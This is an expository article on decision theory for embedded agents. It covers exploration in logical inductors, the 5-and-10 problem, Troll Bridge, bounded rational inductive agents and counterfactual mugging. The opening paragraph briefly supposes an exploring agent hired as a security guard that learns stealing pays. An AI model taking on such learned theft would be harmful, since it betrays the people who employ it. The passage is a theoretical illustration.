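Garrabrant thinks a larger problem is that an action taken while exploring can have different effects from the same action taken by choice. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent that explores applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. A theft that happens only through exploration may be impossible to predict, or the interviewer may not think it worth punishing. The agent could therefore learn that stealing has good results. But if it then stole routinely, the interviewer would see this in its program and not hire it.

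Garrabrant shows the problem in numbers by changing the utility to

Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 × Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1000.

The agent still gains a little by taking the 10, but it gains much more if the market predicts that it will take the 5. This is close to Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a large prize in a box only if it expects the player to leave a smaller prize behind. Here the predictor is the agent's own market, so it has exactly the same information as the agent.

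| | Market is sure of 5 | Market is sure of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes 5 | 0.105 | 0.005 |
| Agent takes 10 | 0.110 | 0.010 |

If the agent always takes the 5, the market comes to expect this and the agent gets 0.105. If it always takes the 10, it gets only 0.010. But exploration only lets the agent compare the two actions at the same price, because the market can't predict when the agent will explore. At any price p, taking the 10 yields (10 + 100p)/1000, which is 0.005 more than taking the 5, so the agent learns to take the 10. With ε = 0.01, its average utility falls from about 0.104, when it mostly took the 5, to about 0.011. If the agent never explored and a rich trader kept it taking the 5 for bad reasons, it would do about ten times better.

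The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Suppose both players start by cooperating. When the agent explores by defecting, the opponent doesn't foresee it and cooperates, so the agent gets 3 instead of 2 and learns to defect. The opponent gradually learns to predict this and defects too. After that, the agent gets 0 instead of 1 when it explores by cooperating. Both players end up with 1. The agent can't discover through random exploration that the opponent's behavior follows the agent's habits.

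Many decision theorists would accept this result. They hold that defecting is rational even against an exact copy of oneself, because neither player's action causes the other's. Soares and Fallenstein disagree, since the two copies must act alike and both do better by cooperating. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* they also favor cooperating with an opponent that is certain to match the agent's action 90% of the time. Cooperating then yields 1.8 on average, compared with 1.2 for defecting. But when an agent explores, its opponent doesn't match the exploratory actions 90% of the time, so the agent never sees these averages in its own data.

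### Troll Bridge

Another problem, Troll Bridge, penalizes exploration. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), Demski gives a version in which an agent gets 5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 10 for crossing. But if the agent crosses only because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0.

An agent that starts out expecting a bad result from crossing the bridge will cross only when it explores. It gets 0 every time it crosses, which seems to confirm its expectation. *Musings on Exploration* calls this an unfair test, because the troll punishes experiments, and an agent needs experiments to learn what its actions cause. The post argues that a similar troll could defeat most standard methods of exploration, and perhaps people too.

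In *Troll Bridge*, a fuller post that credits the results to Eisenstat, Demski agrees that there is nothing wrong with avoiding a fire that has burned you every time. The post mainly concerns an agent that starts out confident and may have crossed safely for a long time. Let X be the claim "if the agent crosses today, it gets 0".

1. Suppose the inductor has a proof of X by the time the agent decides. Then the estimate for crossing is near 0, which is less than 5, so crossing doesn't look best.
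2. If the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring. The troll then blows up the bridge, and the agent gets 0.
3. So if X has a proof, X is true. The agent can prove this too, so by Löb's theorem it can prove X.

From then on, the agent crosses only when it explores. The size of the possible loss makes no difference. In a version that uses the chicken rule instead of exploration, the agent does not cross even if it would lose only 0.000001 in the explosion and gain 10 from a safe crossing.

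One commenter thought this reasoning was sane. In the original version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent's logic is inconsistent, and the agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing is good. Such a proof would imply that its logic is consistent, which a consistent theory like PA can't prove about itself, so the agent is right to stay away. Demski replied by comparing the agent to a chess player who thinks "I would make that move only if I had gone mad, so my later moves would be terrible." Such a player may reject a good move only because they reject it. They should first work out what the move leads to, without assuming madness. The reply seems right about how to evaluate actions, though Demski admits that it wouldn't get the agent across the bridge.

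It isn't certain that the argument works for logical inductors. Demski had not checked his 2017 sketch in detail, and the later post leaves out the proof for this case. Christiano doubted the argument, and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the initial wealth traded to make the agent cross. *Passing Troll Bridge* takes up this question and finds that step 1 probably holds if the price of a sentence jumps to $1 as soon as a proof appears. Step 1 also seems to hold for the 2016 algorithm, because a poor trader can bet without limit on a proved sentence. The feature that saves the agent in the 5 and 10 problem therefore seems to stop it from crossing here.

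The post then changes the budget rule so that the size of a trader's orders depends on how much it has left to lose, even when the orders are safe. A rich enough trader could then keep the estimate for crossing high despite a proof of X, so Step 1 would fail and the agent would probably go on crossing. The argument assumes that reports of past crossings arrive without bias, and relies on an unproved claim that poorer traders who keep making losing bets are very unlikely to catch up with the rich one. The modified market also isn't quite a logical inductor, although the post argues that it keeps all the properties Garrabrant and colleagues proved. The change presumably has a drawback in the 5 and 10 problem, since it would also protect a rich trader that bets against the 10.

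Demski calls this a catch-22. Agents need the chicken rule or something like it to avoid spurious proofs, but the troll exploits that rule. He leaves open whether agents need a different account of what would happen if they acted otherwise, or whether Troll Bridge is too hard.

### Letting others foresee the exploration

In the examples of the guard, the Newcomb-like utility and the imitator, the agent learns the wrong lesson because nobody can foresee its exploration. In *Predictable Exploration*, Demski proposes letting others foresee it, so that the agent learns what happens when it takes an action reliably. A naive version brings back the original problem, because an agent that can foresee its own exploration again has to evaluate actions it knows it won't take. Predictable exploration also works badly in the prisoner's dilemma, where an opponent who foresees cooperation can defect.

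Demski proposes letting an earlier state of the market choose a policy, which is a rule for turning the later market's prices into an action. For example, the day-log n market could choose the policy used on day n. The earlier market can't predict its own exploration, but the day-n market and other players with similar computing time can. One possible policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly above its estimate of the chance that the other player will. An opponent who foresees this policy has a reason to cooperate, so the agent can learn that the policy works well.

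In Garrabrant's Newcomb-like problem, suppose the early market tries the policy "take the 5". The day-n market has time to work this out, so it prices "the agent takes 5" near $1, and the agent gets about 0.105. The policy "take the 10" gets about 0.010, so the agent should now learn to take the 5. Demski reaches the same conclusion for a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing time than the agent but more than the early market. He also applies the method to the subject of Garrabrant's second obstacle, counterfactual mugging, in which it can help to choose before learning a particular fact.

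He nevertheless calls it "just a dirty trick", because the result depends on how early the agent chooses its policy. If the logarithm is to base 2, the agent chooses its policy for roughly the millionth day using the market of day 20, which has only 20 traders. Using a later market would lead to a more sensible choice, but other players might no longer be able to foresee it. Demski has results about what happens in the limit, but no principled way to pick the right moment.

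NicerBot has weaknesses too. It is effectively an imitator, and agents that explore in the ordinary way will learn to defect against it. A shrewder opponent may also defect on purpose until the agent adopts a more generous policy.

Troll Bridge also remains unsolved, because the troll can blow up the bridge whenever the early market is exploring. Choosing an earlier market only delays the failure. Demski expects that market to find the proof that crossing is bad as long as it keeps growing with n, however slowly, and after that the agent will cross only when it explores.

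## Bounded rational inductive agents: choosing by testing promises

The agent in the 5 and 10 problem goes wrong because nothing corrects its estimate for an action it never takes. The agent in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, estimates only the reward for the option it takes. Simple programs compete to recommend an option, each promising a reward, and the agent has to follow those that promise high rewards and keep those promises. An agent that meets this standard is called a bounded rational inductive agent, or BRIA.

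### Two conditions on an agent

In each round t, the agent sees a finite set of options, picks one, states an estimate eₜ of its reward, and then receives a reward rₜ, with both numbers between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define what reward the other options would have given. The agent cares only about the current round. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld gave the example of an agent that should take a blue box with a high reward now, even though taking it lowers the rewards for the next 1,000 rounds.

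A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward hₜ for taking it. Oesterheld compares hypotheses to people advising a novice at chess, one of whom might name a move and promise a 60% chance of winning. The standard is relative to a chosen list of hypotheses, such as all programs that take at most some constant times t² steps in round t. It has two conditions:

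- **No overestimation.** The average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds may be negative, but for any margin ε above 0 it must stay below ε from some T onward.
- **Coverage.** A hypothesis outpromises the agent in a round if hₜ > eₜ. If this happens in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have a set of test rounds in which it took the option the hypothesis recommended. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of rₜ − hₜ over the tests so far, must go to minus infinity along the rounds in which it outpromises the agent.

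Each condition is easy to meet alone: an agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and no hypothesis can outpromise an agent that always estimates 1. Meeting both is demanding. If a hypothesis always delivers the reward it promises, its record can't go to minus infinity, so the agent's estimates must be at least as high as those promises in all but finitely many rounds. The agent's average reward must then be at least as high as its average estimate in the long run.

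The record has to fall without limit because a good hypothesis can have bad luck. If a hypothesis falls 5 short of its promises in early tests but keeps its later ones, the agent can't reject it forever.

### An auction for control of each decision

To show that such agents exist, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer give an algorithm that holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has wealth in an artificial currency and bids the smaller of its promise and its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

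Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a sure payment or a bet that pays 1 if the binary digit of pi at place 2ᵗ after the point is a 1, and 0 otherwise. There are three hypotheses, each with a starting wealth of 1:

- A recommends the bet and promises 0.90.
- B recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount.
- C recommends the bet and promises 0.49.

The first six of these digits, at places 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1. They are easy to compute, but these three hypotheses don't compute them.

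| Round | Sure payment | Bid of A | Bid of B | Bid of C | Reward | Winner's new wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | **0.90** | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0 | A: 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | **0.49** | 0 | C: 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | **0.60** | 0.49 | 0.60 | B: 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | **0.49** | 1 | C: 1.02 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | **0.60** | 0.49 | 0.60 | B: 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | **0.49** | 1 | C: 1.53 |

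A loses nearly all its wealth in one round and can no longer win. From then on, the agent bets when the sure payment is 0.30 and takes the sure payment when it is 0.60, as one would want if the digits are unpredictable. The agent's six estimates add up to 3.57 and its rewards to 3.20. The difference of 0.37 equals the drop in the three hypotheses' combined wealth, from 3.00 to 2.63.

With a fixed starting wealth, a run of zeros could have bankrupted C permanently. The full algorithm therefore starts every hypothesis at 0 and gives each one an allowance forever. One suitable schedule gives 1/(n × i²) to hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, but the combined allowance for all hypotheses in round n is only about 1.64/n, which goes to 0.

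Both conditions follow from how wealth is tracked. Wealth never becomes negative, so the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance. With this schedule, the total allowance is less than 24 over the first million rounds, or 0.000024 per round on average. For coverage, suppose a hypothesis outpromises the agent. Its wealth must have been too low to bid what it promised, or it would have beaten the winning bid. It has therefore lost almost all of its allowance in the rounds it won, which serve as its tests. As the allowance grows without limit, its record in those tests must go to minus infinity.

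The algorithm is much faster than the one for logical induction, because it only has to run the hypotheses and find the highest bid, without searching for prices at which many orders cancel. It can add new hypotheses as slowly as one likes, so it takes only slightly longer than the hypotheses themselves. Except in trivial cases, it can't be quite as fast as they are. If it were, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never take the recommended option, so it would never test this hypothesis, and coverage would fail.

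### Why a hypothesis has to promise something

A simpler learner would try several policies and follow the one with the highest average reward, but it may test them on different problems. Suppose the options are numbers, and the agent receives whichever number it picks. One policy picks the largest number. Another picks the smallest number above 0.5, if there is one. If the agent tests the first policy on 0.2 and 0.4 and the second on 0.6 and 0.9, the first earns 0.4 and the second earns 0.6. The second policy is worse, but it earns more here because its options were better.

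Promises remove this problem because each hypothesis competes using a forecast made for the problem at hand. The first policy can promise 0.4 for one pair and 0.9 for the other, and it keeps both promises. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer note that random testing would also make the comparison fair, as in a medical trial, but they don't want their theory to depend on randomness that the environment can't predict.

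They object to regret minimization, the usual standard for repeated choices with unknown payoffs, for the same reason. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned if it had followed the best adviser on a list, with the contents of each option held fixed. In their version of Newcomb's problem, p is the probability that the agent takes the first option. The first option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes the first option earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, since the second would have paid 1. An agent that always takes the second earns 0.25 and has no regret, so minimizing regret leads to the lower reward.

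A BRIA that makes its choices deterministically learns to take the first option, because a hypothesis that recommends it and promises 0.75 always keeps its promise. Philosophers who think one should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem would side with regret minimization here, and the authors acknowledge that the question is disputed. But their example shows that regret minimization, the usual standard, isn't neutral on it.

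### What the agent learns to choose

Suppose an efficient program can identify an option in each round and calculate a reward that the option is guaranteed to give if the agent takes it. In the long run, a BRIA's average reward will then be at least the average of these guaranteed rewards. The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends this option in each round and promises exactly the guaranteed reward.

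The guarantee only has to hold in rounds where the agent takes the option, so the theorem also covers environments that predict the agent. For example, one option might give a certain reward of 0.5, and another a reward of 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 if it doesn't. A logically omniscient agent can't choose consistently here, because whichever option it knows it will take, the other is worth more. A BRIA never receives the 1, because the second option gives 0 whenever the agent takes it. It learns to take the certain 0.5 in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

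The same theorem solves the 5 and 10 problem, with rewards of 0.5 and 1. A hypothesis that recommends the 10 and promises 1 keeps its promise in every test, so the agent's estimate must be 1 in all but finitely many rounds. To earn 1 on average, the agent must almost always take the 10. A rich hypothesis can interfere only by recommending the 5, and it loses the auction as soon as another hypothesis has enough wealth to bid more than 0.5. It cannot bet against the 10 as Garrabrant's rich trader can.

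Testing also tries bad actions less often than epsilon-exploration does. An agent that explores with a fixed probability of 0.01 tries a bad action about 10,000 times in a million rounds, however often it has failed. Suppose instead that a bad hypothesis has to outbid 0.50 to get its action tried, and the action earns no reward. With the allowance schedule above, all such hypotheses together win fewer than 50 times in the first million rounds. The tests never stop, but they become too rare to affect the long-run average reward.

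The theorem for pseudorandom rewards covers an option whose mean payoffs an efficient program can calculate. If the payoffs are pseudorandom with those means, relative to the agent's computing limits, then the agent's average reward is at least the average of the means. The assumption has to refer to the agent's computing limits because the agent chooses the test rounds. Otherwise, it might happen to test C only when the digit is 0, and C's record would wrongly suggest that the bet is bad.

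In the example with pi, the hypotheses that promise 0.49, 0.499 and so on force the agent's estimate toward at least 0.50. If the sure payment alternates between 0.30 and 0.60, the agent must earn at least 0.55 per round in the long run. If the digits are unpredictable in this sense, an agent repeatedly offered a choice between 0.60 and the value of a remote binary digit learns to take the 0.60, which gives Savage's bettor a reason not to compute the digit.

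### Agents that play each other

Two BRIAs can play a game in which each player's reward depends on both choices. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, dividing the payoffs by 3 gives each player about 0.67 if both cooperate and about 0.33 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. A player who defects therefore gets at least 0.33 whatever the other does. By the theorem about guarantees, a BRIA gets at least 0.33 on average against any opponent, as long as its list includes the simplest hypotheses.

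Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer prove that, for any lists of hypotheses and any pattern of joint play that gives each player more than they could guarantee alone by sticking to one action, there are two BRIAs whose long-run play comes arbitrarily close to that pattern. So two BRIAs can learn to cooperate almost all the time, even though each cares only about the current round. Oesterheld et al. contrast this with regret minimization, which always leads to defection here.

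The proof builds the two agents as a pair. In most rounds, both cooperate and test nothing. In a small fraction of rounds, unpredictable to the hypotheses, one player tests a hypothesis while the other defects. Suppose the players always estimate 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 1 earns only 0.33 in its tests, so its record goes to minus infinity and the agent may reject it.

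But honest hypotheses do just as badly under this construction. A hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises 0.67 would be right in most rounds, but the agent tests it only when the other player defects, so it earns 0. The criterion allows this because it lets an agent choose which rounds count as tests. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is consistent with the criterion, but not that two agents built separately would come to cooperate.

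Oesterheld told Filan that he was still unsure what to expect in such cases. If a BRIA plays an exact copy of itself, the two always act alike. Cooperating then yields a reward of 0.67 and defecting yields 0.33, so they learn to cooperate. They may not learn this if the hypotheses can make the two agents act differently, for instance by basing their recommendations on a pixel in the agent's camera image. Different versions of the paper reach different results, including one in which play converges to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player could gain by changing only their own strategy. In Oesterheld's experiments, the agents generally learned to defect, although the hypotheses were simple and weren't designed to coordinate with the other agent's.

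A similar difficulty arises in Garrabrant's Newcomb-like problem. If the market could predict every choice, including the tests, the 5 would always pay more and a BRIA would learn to take it. But if the market can't predict the tests, an occasional test of the 10 pays more than the 5, as it did for the exploring agent. The 5 also no longer has a fixed guaranteed payoff, because its value depends on the market's prediction, so the theorem doesn't ensure the better result.

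### Slow, costly and unavoidable tests

A larger allowance lets the agent test good hypotheses sooner, but it also funds more testing of bad ones. With an allowance of 1/(n × i²), the tenth hypothesis needs about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to save up 0.50, so even a good hypothesis may wait a very long time for its first test. Replacing n with its square root reduces this to about 660 rounds, but raises the limit on average overestimation in the first million rounds from 0.000024 to about 0.003. Oesterheld likewise told Filan that the speed of learning depends on how soon the right hypothesis gets money and how much other testing the agent does.

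A logical inductor can test a new trader at almost no risk, because a trader with a tiny budget hardly affects the prices. An agent can't give a hypothesis a similarly small influence over a decision. To learn whether advice to exercise more is any good, for example, a person has to follow it. Oesterheld accepts that an agent with a disastrous hypothesis on its list will therefore occasionally make the disastrous decision.

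As in Garrabrant's setup, the agent loses only one round's reward in a disaster, so an agent that can die needs a different theory. Oesterheld suggests that hypotheses could instead promise a discounted sum of future rewards, which the auction would pay out gradually. He hadn't analyzed this in detail, but he pointed out that a hypothesis with a good plan for the next 100 steps has to bid less, because a bad hypothesis may win control halfway through and ruin the plan.

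Because the guarantees concern averages over all rounds, they also allow infinitely many mistakes. If a certain kind of problem comes up only in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, an agent can choose wrongly every time and still satisfy both conditions. Even in a common problem, its choices never settle. Suppose it states each day the most it would pay for a share that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads. It may come to say 50 cents on nearly every day, but it will also give every other answer infinitely often, as the tests require. By contrast, a logical inductor's price for a fixed sentence converges. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer leave open whether their criterion could be strengthened to imply coherence as well.

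They also accept that their theory can't determine the odds at which someone should bet on Goldbach's conjecture tomorrow. Stuart Russell and colleagues had proposed asking which program would perform best on a given machine. This approach applies to a single problem, but the designer still has to find that program, which is generally hard.

### Can repeated problems teach an agent about a single one?

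People disagree about whether one-off decisions need their own theory. In *Formalising decision theory is hard*, Lukas Finnveden (2019) warned that taking a position on a few simple puzzles is far from having a formal theory that solves them. In the comments, Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in learning theory, argued that the usual approach is confused because it treats learning about the world and choosing an action as separate problems. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent must somehow have learned that the predictor is reliable. Any ordinary reinforcement learner (a program that adjusts its behavior according to its rewards) that plays repeatedly will learn to take one box, because that earns more money.

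Kosoy applied the idea to a harder puzzle, XOR blackmail. A reliable predictor sends a homeowner a letter demanding money only if either the house has termites or the homeowner will pay, but not both. Paying doesn't affect the termites. Kosoy's agent uses incomplete models, which predict only some features of the world, and acts on the one that guarantees the highest payoff. Suppose termites occur with probability 0.01 and cost $1,000,000. A model that predicts only the termite rate guarantees an average loss of at most $10,000 per round if the agent refuses to pay. Another model predicts no termites whenever the agent pays. It fits every observation but doesn't predict when letters will come, so it guarantees only that the loss won't exceed $1,000,000. The agent therefore learns to refuse.

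A BRIA that treats each letter as a separate round would learn to pay. Whenever it pays, the house has no termites, so a hypothesis that recommends paying and promises a good result always keeps its promise. Kosoy's agent learns differently because it also counts the rounds in which no letter arrives. So even when a problem repeats, what an agent learns depends on what counts as one round.

Demski agreed with Kosoy that decisions and learning belong together, but he doubted that repetition covers every case. He considered a predictor that learns from the agent's past choices and thinks much more slowly than the agent. Suppose the small box holds $1,000 and the large box holds $1,000,000 or nothing. If the agent leaves the small box behind today, the predictor will fill the large one next time. But if the next meeting is so far off that the agent values that $1,000,000 at only $500 today,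 less than the $1,000 in the small box, the agent will take both boxes at every meeting, although it would prefer to be known as an agent that takes one.

Kosoy replied that such an agent should take both, since it prefers the immediate $1,000. Demski conceded this for the case where the predictor's first guess is fixed. But if the predictor can study the agent's program before they meet, it may guess correctly the first time, and an agent that predictably takes one box then immediately does better. He made the same point about the last such problem an agent expects to face, where no later reward gives it a reason to take one box. If the agent knows which meeting is the last, the reasoning also applies to the one before it, and so on.

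Kosoy then asked how the agent could know that the predictor would be right the first time. It might have met many similar predictors, but then it would again have learned from experience that taking one box earns more. She added that an agent that starts out ignorant can't discount the future steeply, or it would have no time to learn.

Demski answered that an agent can learn by thinking. Before it acts, it could spend part of its time on randomly chosen smaller problems of the same kind, trying only to do well in each. It might notice that it does better when it commits to a choice early, while a slow predictor can still follow its reasoning, and apply this lesson to the real problem. Kosoy found this fairly reasonable. She described a repeated version in which an agent learns that a predictor cooperates if the agent cooperates and doesn't run programs that take too much computation for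 the predictor to simulate.

Practice of this kind seems the most promising way to apply a theory like that of BRIAs to a single decision, but the existing theorems don't show that it works. They constrain only the long-run average, so they allow an agent to practice on a million small problems and then get a large one wrong, because the large one is still a single round.

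## Counterfactual mugging over a fact the agent already knows

An agent can also do badly because it knows something. Garrabrant shows this with a problem in which the agent again takes 5 or 10 each day, this time after learning a random bit bₙ that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A predictor with far more computing power doesn't know the bit, but it can work out what the agent would do given either value. The predictor has its own logical inductor, Q, and the agent's utility is

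Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 × bₙ × Qₙ(Aₙ = 5 given bₙ = 0)) / 1000.

If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward provided that the predictor expects it would have taken the 5 on a 0. If the bit is 0, the agent gets only the value of what it takes. With accurate predictions, its four possible policies yield:

| Policy | Utility if the bit is 0 | Utility if the bit is 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
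| Take 5 on a 0, 10 on a 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| Always take 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Take 10 on a 0, 5 on a 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

An agent that acts on its current beliefs ends up always taking the 10. When the bit is 0, it can't get the reward, and the 10 is worth 0.005 more than the 5. When the bit is 1, the reward depends on what it would have done if the bit had been 0, which it can no longer affect, so the 10 is again worth 0.005 more. A BRIA also tends toward the 10, because on days when the bit is 0, a hypothesis that recommends the 10 can promise 0.010 and deliver it.

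Before it learns the bit, the same agent would prefer to take the 5 on a 0 and the 10 on a 1, which is worth almost six times as much on average. It would bind itself to that policy if it could. Garrabrant counts this as a failure of reflective stability. Demski's *Understanding Trust* similarly calls a decision theory "in some sense inconsistent" if it recommends switching to a different one.

Garrabrant thinks such situations are common. For example, people with nothing to hide may refuse to answer a question, even though refusing does them some social harm, so that a refusal reveals nothing when they do have a secret. He says poker is all about this.

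### Paying after the coin has landed

Vladimir Nesov introduced the original problem in March 2009, in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, an honest and accurate predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the player $10,000, but only if the player would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, so paying now gains nothing. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying was worth

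0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. A player who knew about the game in advance could sign a contract with a $1,000 penalty for refusing. Nesov's player hears about the game only after the toss.

The case for paying looks stronger in a symmetric version. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for $100, and then pays $10,000 if the player would also have paid had it landed the other way. A player who always pays gains $9,900 for certain, and one who always refuses gets nothing.

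Updateless decision theory (UDT) recommends paying. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, Wei Dai described the theory in August 2009, before it had that name. A UDT agent works as follows:

1. It goes back to the prior it had before making any observations.
2. It compares policies, each of which specifies an action for every possible observation.
3. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility under the prior, and takes the action that this policy specifies for what it has actually observed.

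The agent can still use what it learns, since a policy can include rules like "take an umbrella if it rains". But the agent evaluates the whole policy from the earlier state. In Garrabrant's problem, the prior gives each value of the bit a probability of 1/2, so the agent takes the 5 if the bit is 0 and the 10 if it is 1.

The recommendation depends on the prior. One of Nesov's readers imagined a second predictor that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the player has a probability p of meeting this predictor instead of Omega, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Paying is better only if p is below about 0.33.

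Many people find it absurd to pay after they have already lost the coin toss. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that paying would seem less absurd to them if they thought of it as cooperating with their past selves. The post treats this cooperation as a separate consideration from decision theory.

### A digit of pi instead of a coin

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too* (2012) replaces the coin with the millionth digit of pi. Suppose Omega asks for $100 if the digit is even, and pays $10,000 if it is odd and the player would have paid on an even digit. A programmer who can't compute the digit and gives each parity a probability of 1/2 would write a program that pays. But the program may be able to prove that the digit is even, and the post says that from the program's point of view, this is like being asked to pay because 2 + 2 = 4.

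It is no longer clear which prior the agent should go back to. A coherent reasoner never gave the false parity any probability, so the prior must come from before the agent did the calculation. There are many such priors, such as what the agent believed after a second's thought or after a year's.

A commenter on the 2012 post explained why UDT doesn't carry over directly to this problem. A UDT agent starts with a fixed collection of possible worlds and learns from an observation only where it is in that collection. But it can learn something new about the worlds themselves from a calculation, and that changes how much each policy is worth. The commenter tentatively concluded that the agent shouldn't pay.

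Omega's prediction is also harder to define. With a coin, Omega can run the agent's program on the input "tails". But if the digit is odd, it isn't clear what the agent would do after verifying that the digit is even, because any correct check would show that it is odd.

One suggestion in the comments is that Omega compare the lengths of proofs. The false assumption that the digit is even can be used to prove both that the agent pays and that it refuses, so Omega should accept whichever conclusion has the shorter proof. If the program plainly pays whenever Omega asks, the shorter proof will normally be the one that it pays. Another commenter objected that if the digit were very easy to compute, the shortest proof might instead derive a contradiction from the false assumption, and the agent would be penalized for no good reason. The reply was that a mathematical fact can replace a coin only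 if it is hard to prove compared with simple facts about the agent. If the "coin" were the claim that 1 ≠ 1, even the agent's earlier self would have seen no reason to commit to paying.

Another worry is that Omega might already know the digit and offer the game only because it expects to win. One reader suggested that Omega could toss a coin to decide which parity counts as heads. He argued that if the agent can verify that Omega did this, it should pay even when the digit's parity is as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. But then the uncertainty comes from an ordinary coin again.

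### Giving weight to impossible worlds

The 2012 post considers giving the program a fixed "logical prior". The programmer assigns weights to mathematical claims to set how much the program should care about worlds where they hold, and later proofs don't change these weights. The program would therefore keep accepting deals that benefit worlds with a false digit of pi, even after finding that such worlds are contradictory. A commenter objected that an agent should care about things, such as physical or abstract structures, rather than the statements that describe them.

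*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes several attempts to build such a prior. The goal was an agent that pays Omega but still computes the digit if someone offers it an ordinary bet.

The first attempt built theories by adding axioms at random, checking only for short proofs of a contradiction. It could get stuck, because both an axiom and its negation might lead to a short contradiction. The next attempt scored complete theories by the probability that they pass a randomly chosen consistency test, and gave each statement the score of the best theory containing it. A counterfactually implies B if "A and B" scores as high as A alone. By this definition, PA counterfactually implies both that PA is consistent and that it isn't, because PA can be consistently extended either way.

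In the attempt that seemed to work, the agent samples proofs from a weighted mixture of theories, such as PA plus "the billionth digit of pi is even" and PA plus "the billionth digit of pi is odd". One of these theories is inconsistent, but most short proofs in it don't use the contradiction. The agent randomly samples valid proofs that begin with "the agent runs program B" and end with a value for its utility, with short proofs more likely to be chosen. It uses the frequency of each value as that value's probability given B, then runs the program with the highest expected utility.

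The agent chooses a program to run next rather than an action, so it can treat bets and muggings differently. If a bet pays $1 for correctly naming the digit's parity, naming "even" immediately is worth about 50 cents. A program that computes the digit first should win under either theory, so it is worth almost $1. In the mugging, a program that always pays is worth about $4,950, while one that computes the digit and refuses to pay if it is even is worth nothing.

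The author wasn't sure that the final theory should look like this. Someone still has to choose the weights, and the notes assume a suitable choice. The method presumably also fails for easy digits, because the inconsistent theory would then have short proofs of absurd claims about every program.

### A prior that already knows pi

Garrabrant reports that universal inductors don't work as a prior for choosing policies, though they seemed to offer a less arbitrary one. A universal inductor is a logical inductor that receives no theorems and whose prices must also form a probability distribution every day. *Doubts about Updatelessness* explains that conditioning it on the theorems of PA turns it into a logical inductor for PA. This suggested that an agent could choose its policy from the state before the conditioning. Ordinary logical inductors have no such prior.

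A universal inductor can predict pi without knowing any arithmetic. Suppose it receives the binary digits of pi as a plain sequence of bits. A short program can print this sequence, so in the limit the inductor gives the whole infinite sequence a positive probability, say one in a million. The probability of the first n digits falls toward one in a million as n grows. Once it reaches 1.01 in a million, the probability that all the remaining digits are those of pi, given the first n, is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. An agent that has seen enough digits is therefore almost certain of the distant ones. A universal inductor represents uncertainty about which theory is true, not the uncertainty about the result of a calculation that the mugging requires.

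### Stopping the market early

In policy selection, Demski's two-stage method from 2017, an early market on day f(n) chooses a policy for using a later one. For Garrabrant's random bits, it is easy to choose an early enough day, because the deductive process doesn't publish bₙ until day n. A digit of pi has no publication date, and the market's prices can reflect it as soon as its traders can compute it.

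Suppose Garrabrant's bit is 1 if some digit of pi is odd and 0 if it is even, and that computing the digit takes 10¹² steps. If traders can use m² steps on day m, they could compute the bit from about day 1,000,000. Compared with always taking the 10, a policy of taking the 5 when the bit is 0 gains 0.1 if the bit is 1 and loses 0.005 if it is 0. The early market should therefore choose this policy if its price for "the bit is 1" is above 0.005/0.105, or about 5 cents.

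- If the agent stops the early market on day 20, only 20 traders have joined. They might price the claim at 2 cents for no good reason, and the agent would then always take the 10 and average 0.010. They might also favor some much worse policy.
- Suppose the market has learned by day 10,000 to price such digits near 50 cents. If the agent stops it then, it chooses to take the 5 on a 0, and the agent averages 0.0575.
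- By day 2,000,000, the market may already know the bit. If the bit is 0, it sees only the cost of taking the 5 and chooses the 10. A predictor that works through the same reasoning with the bit set to 0 will foresee this, so the agent gets no reward when the bit is 1 either. It averages 0.010 again.

There may be no day when the market's other prices are sensible but it has not yet worked out the digit. If the digit is fixed, such as the trillionth, any f that keeps growing will eventually reach a day when the market can compute it. Demski's claim that the agent learns to pay applies only if the digits stay too hard for the early market to compute.

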